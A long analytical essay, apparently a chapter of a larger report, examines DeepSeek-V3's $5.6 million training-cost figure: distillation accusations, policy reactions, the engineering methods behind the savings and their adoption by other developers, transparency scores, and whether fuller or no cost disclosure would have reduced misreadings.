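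Vaishnaw treated the cost of a model's final training run as the full cost of the model, but his conclusion still holds. Even if developing V3 cost $200 million in total, a $1.2 billion programme could pay for something similar, though skilled engineers would be harder to find than the money.

The government's later decisions allowed for more than one training run. In April 2025 it chose the start-up Sarvam AI to build a national model and gave the company 4,096 H100s for six months. If used constantly, those chips would provide about 18 million GPU hours, more than six times the V3 figure.

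European reactions were more mixed. Mercer and colleagues repeated an estimate that V3 had cost a fiftieth as much as comparable models, a larger gap than any of the AI Index's ratios. They thought DeepSeek showed that good engineering could replace brute force. But Italy blocked the app, for reasons unrelated to training cost, while its privacy regulator investigated how DeepSeek handled personal data.

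### Did the low cost depend on American models?

Some American officials and companies gave another explanation for DeepSeek's success, that it had distilled American models. In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a stronger model and trains its own model to give similar answers. This is much cheaper than paying experts to write the answers. Distillation is common and legal, and DeepSeek openly used R1's answers to improve smaller models. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing ones.

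On 29 January 2025 OpenAI said that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models". David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, claimed there was "substantial evidence" of it. Mercer and colleagues, who quote both statements, wrote in early February that no further analysis or confirmation had followed. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in autumn 2024. The timing would fit the development of V3 and R1, but neither OpenAI nor Microsoft published the evidence.

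In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 150,000 of these exchanges, less than 1%, to DeepSeek and about 13 million to MiniMax.

The accusation became official in September 2026, when three US security agencies said that six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, had distilled American models on an "industrial scale". In November Reuters reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

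None of this is direct evidence about V3, which DeepSeek released 14 months before Anthropic's accusation. The public evidence on V3 in particular is thin:

- Soon after its release, users found that V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT. Deliberate distillation could cause this, but so could the many ChatGPT answers that people had posted on the web.
- The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes about 1.5 million examples for post-training. DeepSeek took the reasoning examples from an early R1 model and most of the others from its own V2.5, with people checking the answers.
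- In material published with the Nature paper on R1, DeepSeek wrote that V3's pre-training data came from web pages and e-books. It acknowledged that some pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly, but denied including such data on purpose.

DeepSeek has admitted indirect learning in V3's pre-training but denied deliberate distillation. OpenAI may hold private records that contradict the denial, but outsiders can't assess them.

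Even proof of distillation would not make the V3 figure false. Processing a token takes the same arithmetic whether a person or a model wrote it, so the GPU hours would be the same. Distillation could explain why V3 performed so well for the amount of computing it used.

How much it could explain depends on the scale, and prices give a rough idea of what was practical. GPT-4o cost $10 per million output tokens in late 2024, according to Taboga. The table shows what DeepSeek would have paid for different amounts of GPT-4o output, assuming 1,000 tokens per answer.

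| Text bought from GPT-4o | Tokens | Answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of V3's post-training examples | 1.5 billion | 1.5 million | $15,000 |
| 1% of V3's pre-training text | 148 billion | 148 million | $1.5 million |
| 10% of V3's pre-training text | 1.48 trillion | 1.48 billion | $14.8 million |

Buying a tenth of the pre-training text from OpenAI would have cost more than twice as much as the training run. Even 1% would have taken nine times as many answers as Anthropic later counted for three companies combined, and OpenAI would probably have noticed. The post-training examples would have been cheap and much easier to hide, and a small set of good answers can greatly improve how a model reasons and responds. If DeepSeek did distil OpenAI's models for V3, it most likely did so in post-training.

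The political argument is about whether China can lead or only follow. If Chinese developers depend on American models, they can get close to the best models cheaply but will struggle to pass them, and American companies can slow them down by guarding access. V3's cost would then be the cost of catching up, and a poor guide to what it costs to develop such a model first. But most of V3's saving over Llama 3.1 405B came from using fewer parameters per token, which distilling American models doesn't explain.

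### Did the race talk change anything?

A year later, Siegler (2026) wrote in *DeepSought* that the episode was a Sputnik moment "that sputtered", though still partly a wake-up call.

The launch of Sputnik led the United States to create NASA and the research agency now called DARPA, and to pass a law funding science education, within a year. DeepSeek prompted no similar response. In May 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half. The proposal mostly spared AI research, and Congress later rejected most of the cut.

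Many of the policies that speakers linked to DeepSeek predated its fame. Trump signed an executive order on American dominance in AI on 23 January, four days before the crash, and Lehane quoted it at the top of his letter. Lehane also wrote that his proposals came from or updated OpenAI's *Economic Blueprint*, which the company had first published a week before R1's release. In a July 2024 Washington Post article, Altman had described a contest between democratic and authoritarian AI. That November, a congressional commission on China had recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as people.

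Andreessen's firm, a16z, had also warned repeatedly about losing to China, according to an article reposted as Kowatek's *How DeepSeek changed Silicon Valley's AI landscape*. The article says that DeepSeek made the danger seem more tangible, and that the firm had invested in several developers of open models. On this view, people who already believed in a race took DeepSeek as confirmation, and would have found another example if V3 had cost ten times as much.

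The dates fit that view for most of the policies, but support for open models may be an exception. Opponents of open models had worried that China would copy American ones. Once a Chinese company was giving away one of the best models in the world, supporters could argue that America needed open models of its own to compete for users. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, took up this argument, encouraging open models partly because they could become global standards, which it said gave them geostrategic value.

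Even here, DeepSeek was probably not the only cause, and it seems to have strengthened a position that was already winning. Biden's Commerce Department had recommended in July 2024 that the government not restrict open models for the time being, and Vance had supported open models before he became vice president.

Companies changed their behaviour more visibly, though some of the changes had other causes. Altman had said on 17 January, before R1 came out, that OpenAI's o3-mini reasoning model was about two weeks away, although its release on 31 January looked like a response to R1. Mercer and colleagues reported that OpenAI had cut prices twice within days, but thought it too early to tell whether DeepSeek had led OpenAI to speed up its next product. OpenAI made a clearer change in August, when it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. When users asked Altman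 about DeepSeek in January, he had said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on openness.

Changes in public opinion are harder to establish. Tim Fist, who testified to Congress about whether DeepSeek had been a Sputnik moment, said that people used its chatbot more than 800 million times in March 2025, but that shows interest in a free product rather than fear of China. To measure DeepSeek's effect on the race framing, researchers would need to compare answers to the same poll question, or counts of race language in speeches and news, from before and after January 2025. No such study seems to be public.

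By autumn 2025, the race had become an argument for spending more. OpenAI (2025) told the White House in October that it was pleased the Action Plan had linked America's lead to chips, data, talent and energy. Nine months earlier, investors had sold chip and power shares because DeepSeek seemed to show that AI needed fewer chips and less power.

The US government had also begun to dispute that DeepSeek was cheap. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance on 13 tests. This compared what users paid for two later models, so it was not evidence about V3's training cost. The centre also had a stake in the result, since the Action Plan had asked it to assess Chinese models and it recommended American ones in its report.

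## What did other developers do with DeepSeek's published methods?

The cost table takes up a few lines of the V3 report, which is about 50 pages long. Most of the rest explains how DeepSeek built and trained the model, and engineers elsewhere could use those methods whether or not they accepted the $5.6 million cost figure.

### How DeepSeek kept the cost down

The mixture of experts saved the most, because V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token. The design also reduces computation when the model serves users, but the chips still have to hold all the parameters in memory. DeepSeek therefore processes users' prompts on groups of 32 H800s, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025).

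The difficulty is keeping all the experts busy. If the router keeps choosing the same few, the chips that hold them fall behind while others wait, and the neglected experts learn little. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse at predicting text. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes a different method, which gives each expert i an adjustable bonus b_i:

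chosen experts = the 8 with the highest s_i + b_i

Here s_i is the router's score for that expert on the current token. After each training step, DeepSeek lowered the bonus of overloaded experts and raised that of underused ones by the same fixed amount. The bonus affects only which experts the model uses, while the original scores still determine how much each one contributes.

Multi-head latent attention saves memory by compressing the data a model stores about earlier tokens as it writes. The model keeps this data so that it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for each new token. Zhao and colleagues put V3's compressed version at 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore needs about 7 gigabytes instead of 52, on chips with 80 gigabytes each. This mainly reduces serving costs, because more conversations fit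 on the same chips, while training doesn't use the stored data.

FP8 is arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. In theory it doubles the speed of multiplication and halves the memory needed to store the numbers. But an 8-bit number has at most 256 values, so the software first scales numbers to fit the range. If thousands of numbers share one scale, fitting a single very large one shrinks the rest towards zero. DeepSeek used a separate scale for every 128 intermediate values and for every 128-by-128 block of parameters. It also found that the H800 adds up 8-bit products imprecisely, with errors of up to nearly 2% in one test, so it moved the running totals to more precise circuits at short intervals.

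In practice, FP8 makes training much less than twice as fast. *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025) reports up to 22% faster training than with 16-bit numbers, in tests that included a 7-billion-parameter model. If V3 gained as much, pre-training it without FP8 would have taken roughly 600,000 more GPU hours, or $1.2 million at DeepSeek's price of $2 per GPU hour.

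DualPipe reduces the time chips spend waiting for data from one another. DeepSeek divided V3's layers among 16 groups of chips, which work like stations on an assembly line, and spread the experts over several servers. Sending tokens to their experts and back took about as long as the calculations, so chips that did one after the other would have spent about half their time waiting. DualPipe feeds text into the line from both ends and lets a chip calculate on one batch while it exchanges data for another. This required DeepSeek to keep two copies of the parameters. Without any overlap, pre-training could have taken nearly twice as many GPU hours, though older scheduling methods would have avoided some of the waiting.

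| Technique | Size of the effect | Mainly reduces | Known before V3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | A tenth of Llama 3.1 405B's arithmetic per token | Training and serving costs | Yes, from Google and earlier DeepSeek models |
| Multi-head latent attention | A seventh of Llama 3.1 405B's stored data per token | Serving costs | Yes, from DeepSeek's V2 |
| FP8 | Up to 22% faster training in a later test | Training costs, and memory | Yes, but DeepSeek claimed the first proof on an extremely large model |
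| DualPipe | Hides traffic that takes about as long as the calculations | Training costs | No, but it builds on older scheduling methods |

### Who used the methods?

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025. Sebastian Raschka, who compares the architectures of open models, calls it basically the same design as V3 with more experts and fewer attention heads, the parallel units that relate each token to earlier ones. Both models have 61 layers and use 8 experts per token besides the shared one, but K2 picks the 8 from 384 instead of 256. In Moonshot's small-scale experiments, a model with V3's ratio of available to selected experts needed about 15% more computation than one with K2's ratio to reach the same error. Moonshot halved the number of attention heads because the extra ones greatly increased the computation needed for long prompts and improved the model only slightly.

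Moonshot took much less of the engineering. It rejected DualPipe because a second copy of a trillion-parameter model would use too much memory. It stored some intermediate values as 8-bit numbers but didn't calculate in that format, because it feared a loss of quality. By the rule of six, K2's pre-training took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 8% less than V3's. A developer could therefore get V3's main saving without two of its best-known techniques.

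Other Chinese developers were selective too. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a review in Chinese, places V3, K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 on the same main line of design. But Qwen3 has no expert that every token uses. One of its developers told Raschka that this was because the team had found no significant benefit. Zhipu AI's GLM-5 adopted DeepSeek's compressed attention in February 2026. Later that year, Kimi K3 used a version of it in 24 of its 93 layers, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*.

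The closest Western match to DeepSeek-V3 is Mistral Large 3, from the French company Mistral. It uses 41 billion of its 675 billion parameters per token, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025). Raschka examined the published weights and found that the model uses V3's architecture, but with half as many experts, each twice as large. Mistral has its own way of splitting text into tokens, so he thinks it trained the model from scratch and didn't start from V3's weights. Mistral published no technical report that might have explained the resemblance.

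The American company Arcee AI credited DeepSeek. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that uses 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters per token. Its expert layers follow DeepSeek's design, and its method of splitting text builds on V3's. Two smaller Trinity models also use DeepSeek's method of balancing load across experts, with a small adjustment.

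That method caused trouble in the large model, whose first runs were unstable. Sirovatka and colleagues suspected the fixed steps, since a bonus that always moves by the same amount can't settle and keeps jumping back and forth around the right value. They made the step depend on how far an expert was from the average load:

step ∝ tanh(2 × (average load − expert's load) ÷ average load)

DeepSeek had trained V3 without restarting from an earlier point, but Arcee had to fix part of the recipe. It used the tanh function to calculate corrections. The function's output levels off at 1, which limits large corrections, and shrinks towards zero as the load approaches the average. Arcee also smoothed the steps over time. After these and other changes, the final run finished without any sudden jumps in error.

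DeepSeek also released working code over five days in late February 2025. It included DeepEP, which moves tokens between experts; DeepGEMM, which does 8-bit multiplication; and code for compressed attention and DualPipe. *FP8-Flow-MoE* (2025), a paper on 8-bit training, cites both DeepEP and DeepGEMM, though citations are weak evidence of how many developers ran the code. Huawei's engineers said DeepSeek's methods for serving V3 and R1 on H800s were valuable references for running the models on Huawei's own hardware.

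DeepSeek also borrowed from its rivals. For V4 it adopted Muon, a method of adjusting parameters during training, which Moonshot had already used for K2. *DeepSeek-V4* also replaces V3's compressed attention with newer methods and drops a rule that limited each token to experts on four servers. It keeps the basic expert design with minor changes.

### Would American companies have got there anyway?

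Amodei expected American companies to apply DeepSeek's innovations to much larger models. In the same essay, he predicted that they would soon match V3's costs, but that prediction did not depend on their copying DeepSeek.

The best evidence for independent progress is Grok 2.5, xAI's main model in 2024. It was closed when V3 came out, but xAI released the weights in 2025, and they showed that the model is a mixture of experts. At least one American company was therefore already using the basic idea. Grok 2.5 has only eight large experts, however, which Raschka calls an older style, and nobody outside xAI knows what it cost to train.

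OpenAI's gpt-oss is also a mixture of experts, but it lacks V3's shared expert and compressed attention. That looks more like separate development than copying, though OpenAI could have learned from DeepSeek's report without adopting the same parts. Raschka also thinks OpenAI built gpt-oss specifically for open release. If so, it is weak evidence about the company's closed models.

It is less clear whether Meta used DeepSeek's methods. The Information reported in January 2025, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had cut its costs. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors the same month that DeepSeek had made advances Meta hoped to use. In April Meta released Llama 4, the first Llama models to use a mixture of experts. Its model card lists 2.38 million H100 hours for training the Maverick version, a thirteenth of the figure for Llama 3.1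 405B.

Meta may still have chosen that design before it heard of V3. Llama 4 came out just over three months after DeepSeek's report, which is little time to redesign and train a large model. Maverick also has fewer and larger experts than V3 and a different kind of attention. DeepSeek could more easily have influenced the later stages of Llama 4's development or the models that followed.

Amodei was probably right that the largest American companies didn't need to learn about mixtures of experts from DeepSeek. Whether they had already matched V3's costs by late 2024 is still unknown, because they have published so little. Smaller companies such as Arcee, which could least afford to test every design themselves, clearly benefited from the published work.

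### Did others publish comparable figures?

Developers of open models were publishing GPU hours well before V3. Meta did so for its Llama models, and *Pythia* (2023), which describes a set of small research models, gives a fuller account than DeepSeek's table because it includes a total for the whole project. Training one model of each size took 136,070 GPU hours on A100s. The whole project took 544,280, four times as many, because the team trained two versions of each model and then had to train them all again.

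The most notable disclosure after V3 came from OpenAI, which had withheld GPT-4's training compute in 2023, citing competition and safety. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 2.1 million H100 hours for the larger model and just over a tenth as many for the smaller one. At $2 an hour, the larger model's training would cost $4.2 million.

It is hard to judge efficiency from the gpt-oss figure because OpenAI didn't publish the number of training tokens. The larger model uses about 5 billion parameters per token. If its chips had run as fast as V3's and done only pre-training, they could have processed about 85 trillion tokens, nearly six times as many as V3 was trained on. More likely, the figure includes a lot of reinforcement learning, or the chips ran more slowly because the model uses so few parameters per token.

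MiniMax's cost disclosure for its M1 model looks most like DeepSeek's. The reported cost of $0.53 million works out to about $2 per GPU hour, the price DeepSeek had assumed, but it covers only reinforcement learning. The team behind Apertus, which *Buy versus Build an LLM* describes as serving the public interest, also reported using roughly 6 million GPU hours. Public projects have other reasons to account for their spending, so this disclosure may have had nothing to do with DeepSeek.

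*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) contains a table much like V3's. Its seven entries add up to about 53,000 GPU hours on H200 chips, a small total because the developers continued training an existing model. They state that the table excludes tests, discarded runs, retries and ablations. That list is longer than DeepSeek's, but neither team gives figures for the excluded work.

Other developers have published much less. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512-NVFP4* says that Mistral trained Large 3 on 3,000 H200s but not for how long, so readers can't calculate the cost. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, Moonshot said that K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's. That ratio compares improvement per unit of computing, and nobody can convert it into GPU hours without knowing the starting point.

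| Model | Published training figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia (2023) | GPU hours by model size, plus a total with repeated runs | Price |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | GPU hours by stage, and dollars at $2 an hour | Experiments and earlier research |
| MiniMax-M1 (2025) | Chips, duration and dollars for reinforcement learning | Earlier training |
| gpt-oss (2025) | Total GPU hours | Tokens, stages and price |
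| Mistral Large 3 (2025) | Number of chips | Duration |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | Efficiency compared with its predecessor | GPU hours |
| Indic model (2026) | GPU hours by stage | Tests, discarded runs, retries and ablations |

DeepSeek gave no cost for V4, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't seem to have published GPU hours for any of their leading closed models. V3's table may have encouraged a few developers to publish similar figures, but it didn't create a common standard, and developers still disclose less about the most expensive training runs than about others.

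### What did the paper add to the weights?

Much of V3's design would have spread even if DeepSeek had released the weights with no report. The files show the number of layers and experts, the shared expert and the compressed attention. The features that other developers most visibly took from V3 could all be found in those files. Raschka similarly worked out the architecture of Mistral Large 3 without a technical report.

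Other developers needed DeepSeek's papers or code to learn its training methods, because the released model files don't fully reveal them. DeepSeek released V3's weights as 8-bit numbers, which suggests FP8 training but doesn't prove it, since developers often train a model with 16 bits and convert it to 8 afterward. The files contain the final bonus for each expert but not the rule used to set it. They contain nothing about DualPipe, which only schedules the chips' work.

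The report also gave other developers evidence that DeepSeek's methods worked together. A team deciding whether to risk millions of dollars on one run would want to know that DeepSeek had completed a similar run without having to repeat any of it. DeepSeek had also tested FP8 in a full-size run as well as on smaller models. Moonshot's refusal to calculate in FP8 suggests that this evidence hadn't convinced everyone by mid-2025.

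The GPU hours gave rivals a more useful target than the dollar cost. Engineers couldn't have worked out the hours from the model's weights. With the published figure, they could compare it with the hours their own cluster would need to train on the same number of tokens, then calculate the cost at the price they actually paid per GPU hour.

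## Would a fuller cost figure, or none, have had better effects?

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* discloses what the $5.6 million leaves out, but readers could easily miss it. The exclusions appear in one sentence of the introduction, straight after the report gives "total training costs" of $5.576 million. The abstract says V3 needed "only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training" and mentions no exclusions, while the caption of the cost table gives only the assumed rental price. Anyone who copied the number from the abstract or the table had good reason to think it was complete.

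### How the caveat disappeared

DeepSeek gave no cost for R1 in January 2025, so RCR Wireless, the investment firm a16z and others wrongly used V3's. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) repeated the mistake. It put R1's training cost at under $6 million, compared it with a "$100M+ training run", and concluded that American export controls had failed. It didn't say whose run that was or what the sum covered.

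An appendix to *DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents an AI fact-checker for long research reports, contains an odder example. One claim it checked was that V3 had cost about $5.6 million and used "2,788M" GPU hours. The checker marked this wrong, correctly in the case of the hours. DeepSeek's table gives 2788K and its abstract gives 2.788M, and the claim mixed the two, overstating the hours a thousandfold. But the checker also wrongly called the $5.6 million a "community-derived estimate" that DeepSeek's paper did not report. Its evidence was a sentence from the abstract, which has no dollar figure, and a post on Medium. Wang and colleagues reviewed the verdict, discussed only the unit error, and listed the verdict among their correct examples.

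News reports dropped the caveat again in September 2025, when DeepSeek published the $294,000 cost of turning V3 into R1. Reuters' *DeepSeek's Hit AI Model Cost Much Less to Train than Reported* (2025) opens by giving that sum as the cost of training R1, and its headline implies that the earlier figure was too high. ITPro's headline, *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water on big tech's massive AI spending*, compares one stage of one model's training with budgets that mostly pay for chips and data centres.

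Other writers were more careful. SemiAnalysis compared the $6 million headline to presenting the cost of one part in a product's bill of materials as the cost of the whole product. In a note on its cost table, *Buy versus Build an LLM* warns that published training costs often cover only the final run. Taboga separately lists V3's cost, what that figure excludes, and R1's extra $294,000, and adds that the claims about DeepSeek's efficiency were mostly self-reported.

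### A precise number among guesses

Even careful readers had little to compare the figure with. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists 25 models but gives a dollar cost for a whole training run for only two, V3 and Olmo 3.1. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had published nothing similar for their leading models. For OpenAI, people relied on a 2023 remark by Sam Altman that, according to ITPro, put the cost of training at more than $100 million.

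Later estimates show how much the choice of comparison matters. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The table divides various American figures by V3's disclosed training cost.

| American number | What it covers | Multiple of the V3 figure |
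|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, $20 million to $50 million | Amodei's "a few $10M's", scope unclear | 4 to 9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, $62 million | Meta's GPU hours at $2 each | 11 |
| GPT-4, $79 million | AI Index estimate of training compute | 14 |
| OpenAI, more than $100 million | Altman's remark, scope unclear | More than 18 |
| OpenAI, about $500 million | Epoch AI's estimate for all final runs in 2024 | 90 |
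| OpenAI, about $5 billion | Epoch AI's estimate for all research computing in 2024 | 900 |

Only the Llama row compares the same kind of cost at the same price. Meta had published the hours for Llama five months before V3 came out, but readers had to find a price and multiply to get a dollar figure. Altman's $100 million needed no conversion and was much easier to quote.

### How transparency researchers rated DeepSeek

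*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores AI companies on 100 pieces of information they might disclose. It has separate indicators for the computing used in the final training run, the computing used when research is included, and the cost of building the model. Many readers of the V3 figure missed these distinctions.

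DeepSeek scored 32 out of 100 in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), against an average of 41 for the 13 companies. The index calls this a poor score for a company that releases open weights. But DeepSeek did better on the 34 indicators about what goes into a model, such as data, computing and cost. CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, which scores R1 together with the V3 base, shows at least 11 points there. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each got at most 3. DeepSeek therefore earned at most 21 of the other 66 points, which cover subjects such as risk testing and how people use the model, against an average of about 32.

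DeepSeek got points for disclosing its hardware, training time and number of tokens. It got none for a computing total that included research. It also got none for the final run's computing, because the rules require a number of FLOP and DeepSeek had published GPU hours. The score for the final run seems harsh, since the scorers noted that outsiders could estimate the FLOP, which takes one multiplication with V3's parameter and token counts. The point for "internal compute allocation" seems generous, because that indicator covers how a company divides computing among its teams, and DeepSeek gave only the stages of its final runs.

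DeepSeek's main rivals did not respond by becoming more open. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 58 in 2024 and then fell. Stricter criteria explain some of the fall, since only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same. But AI21 Labs, which had published its training compute in 2024, stopped doing so. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* says that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google released its report for Gemini 2.5 late.

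Epoch AI tested DeepSeek's figures by calculating how heavily DeepSeek had used its chips and comparing V3's computing with that of Llama 3 70B. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* presents V3's methods as an example of a general trend, in which better techniques and data make models about three times cheaper to develop each year. Epoch AI also wrote there that it could only "presume" R1 had cost a fraction of what OpenAI's o1 did.

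### If DeepSeek had published no cost

Outsiders could still have estimated the cost of V3's training run. Denain and Wu convert computing into dollars with this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU hour

Utilisation is the share of the chip's peak speed that the run achieves, and 3,600 converts seconds into hours. They assume 15% to 35% utilisation for pre-training, a price of $1.50 to $3.00, and a peak of 989 trillion operations a second for the H800. The table applies those ranges to V3's pre-training.

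| What DeepSeek discloses | Computing | GPU hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU hours, parameters and tokens (what happened) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.66 million | $4 million to $8 million |
| Parameters and tokens | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.6 million to 6.2 million | $4 million to $18 million |
| Parameters only | 1.4 to 8.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.1 million to 15 million | $1.6 million to $45 million |

Without the GPU hours, people would still have known that the run cost millions of dollars, not hundreds of millions. Leaving out the token count would have mattered more, because nobody can read it from the weights. The last row assumes a count between 6.1 trillion tokens, as in Olmo 3.1, and 36 trillion, as in Alibaba's Qwen3. With that range, V3 could have used between a twenty-eighth and a fifth of the arithmetic that Llama 3.1 405B needed, and an analyst could not have said whether the improvement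 was modest or very large. If DeepSeek had also withheld the weights and parameter counts, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, this method would have given no estimate.

Withholding the cost would have prevented some bad headlines, but other numbers would probably have taken its place, perhaps SemiAnalysis's figure of $1.6 billion for all of DeepSeek's servers. That figure overstates V3's cost far more than the disclosed $5.6 million understates it. R1's low price would still have worried investors.

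### If DeepSeek had published a fuller cost

A fuller cost statement for V3 could have fitted in a table about the size of the one DeepSeek printed. This version uses outsiders' estimates where DeepSeek has published no figures.

| Cost of developing DeepSeek-V3 | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $5.6 million | 2.788 million H800 hours at an assumed $2 |
| Experiments, failed runs and other research computing | $20 million to $50 million | Epoch AI's ratios for three other developers |
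| Staff | $15 million to $45 million a year | About 150 people, assumed pay |
| Hardware: the 2,048-chip cluster | About $55 million to buy | SemiAnalysis's implied price per GPU |
| Hardware: all GPUs the company bought | More than $500 million | SemiAnalysis, no named source |
| Not included | R1, data purchases, serving users | |

The line for experiments relies on Denain and Wu, who compared final training runs with all research computing at three companies. Final runs took 9.6% of the spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) and 22.6% at MiniMax. If V3's run took a share s of the research computing behind it, the rest cost:

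$5.576 million × (1 ÷ s − 1)

This puts the cost of V3's experiments at $19 million using MiniMax's share and $53 million using OpenAI's. MiniMax's share is the least certain, because it depends heavily on a video model whose training cost Denain and Wu had to guess. Without that model, the share falls to about 12% and the estimate for V3 rises to about $40 million. Three companies are also a small sample, and DeepSeek may have worked differently from all of them.

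The training run, the experiments and a year's pay add up to $40 million to $100 million. This total excludes hardware costs because they overlap with the rental price. It is lower than the earlier range of $50 million to a little over $200 million, whose upper end was based on DeepSeek keeping 10,000 chips busy on V3 for a year.

DeepSeek knows its own spending and could have replaced most of these ranges with single numbers. It had an obvious reason to leave out the hardware, since a full list of its chips would have interested American export officials. But it could have added a row to its cost table reading "earlier research and experiments: not counted" without revealing anything. People copy tables more often than the sentences around them, so that row might have prevented more errors than any other change.

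Listing costs separately doesn't always stop readers from taking one of them for the total. DeepSeek broke R1's $294,000 down by stage and published V3's cost elsewhere, and Reuters still reported $294,000 as the cost of training R1. A fuller statement of V3's cost would have given careful reporters a better number, but others could still have quoted the smallest one.

### If American companies had published theirs

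If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already published the GPU hours and assumed price of their own final training runs when V3 came out, readers could have compared its cost with equivalent figures. Amodei said only after the crash that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If Anthropic had said so in mid-2024, investors would have known that a leading American model already cost much less than $100 million to train, and V3 would have looked less like a break with the past.

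| Misreading | No published cost | Fuller statement | American figures alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3's cost attached to R1 | Less likely | Still likely | Still likely |
| One run taken for all development | Still possible | Much less likely | Still likely |
| One run compared with a rival's whole budget | Less likely | Less likely | Much less likely |
| Guesses used for rivals' costs | Still likely | Still likely | Gone |
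| $5.6 million called a community estimate | Would have been true | Less likely | Still possible |

These are judgements, and Meta's GPU hours were neglected, which is a reason not to expect too much from the last column. But the American figures would have removed an error that DeepSeek could not have fixed by itself. A fuller statement from DeepSeek would have been the easiest improvement. Publishing nothing looks like the worst of the three options, because it would have prevented some misquotation only by removing information that careful readers used well.

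### The case for publishing

Published chip hours let outsiders check a developer's claims. Epoch AI could use them to show that V3's chips had worked at an ordinary rate, which made hidden costs in the final run less plausible. The model's parameter and token counts already gave the amount of arithmetic, but nobody could have calculated the chips' efficiency at the time without the hours. The dollar figure added only an assumed price. DeepSeek still disclosed too little for a comparison like Denain and Wu's, which also needs the company's research spending.

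Publishing a cost figure can also correct false beliefs. Many people thought a strong model required a $100 million training run, and V3 was good evidence against that. But many of them then wrongly believed that $5.6 million would cover developing such a model from scratch, when $100 million was a better guide to that cost.

Officials hardly used the V3 figure and were more interested in which chips DeepSeek had. Governments might still want to know how little computing a strong model needs, especially since a run of V3's size was far below the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. But the figure was useful mainly to analysts such as Heim and Huang, who advised on the controls and needed to know how small the cluster was.

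The last argument concerns replication. Because DeepSeek had published its GPU hours, readers could compare them with the speed that Nvidia's engineers reached with the same architecture. But nobody outside DeepSeek can repeat the whole run, because the company did not release the training data. Stanford CRFM gave it no points for making the data replicable. Engineers can repeat the methods, but to do so they need the rest of the paper more than the cost figure.

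### The case against publishing

A cost figure may help efficient methods spread, even though it doesn't explain how they work. Denain and Wu point out that most research computing goes on finding out what works, so followers can save money by learning from the leaders. Sometimes followers only need to learn that something is possible, and India's technology minister cited V3's cost as evidence of this kind when he defended a national AI programme. But the evidence that followers really save on experiments is weak. MiniMax spent a larger share on final runs than OpenAI, as would be expected if followers needed fewer experiments, but Z.ai's share was about the same as OpenAI's. V3's weights and paper also provided far more information than its cost figure did.

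Some people worry that cheap results push rivals to race. R1 would have put much the same pressure on OpenAI even if DeepSeek had kept V3's training cost secret, because Altman was responding to R1's quality for its price when he promised to bring some releases forward.

The best-supported objection to publishing partial cost figures is that people misuse them, as many journalists, investors and scholars did with DeepSeek's. This is mostly a reason to make the tables clearer. The objection also applies to publishing no figure, since Altman's vague $100 million misled people too.

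Companies also have an incentive to report whichever number makes them look best. DeepSeek chose which runs to count and what price to assume, and described the result as the cost of "full training". It left out the cost of the R1-series model that had produced some of V3's post-training data. If low costs become a way to win attention, developers could move more work out of the final run and into stages they don't count. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models before the final V4 model, and a company could easily leave such models out of its total.

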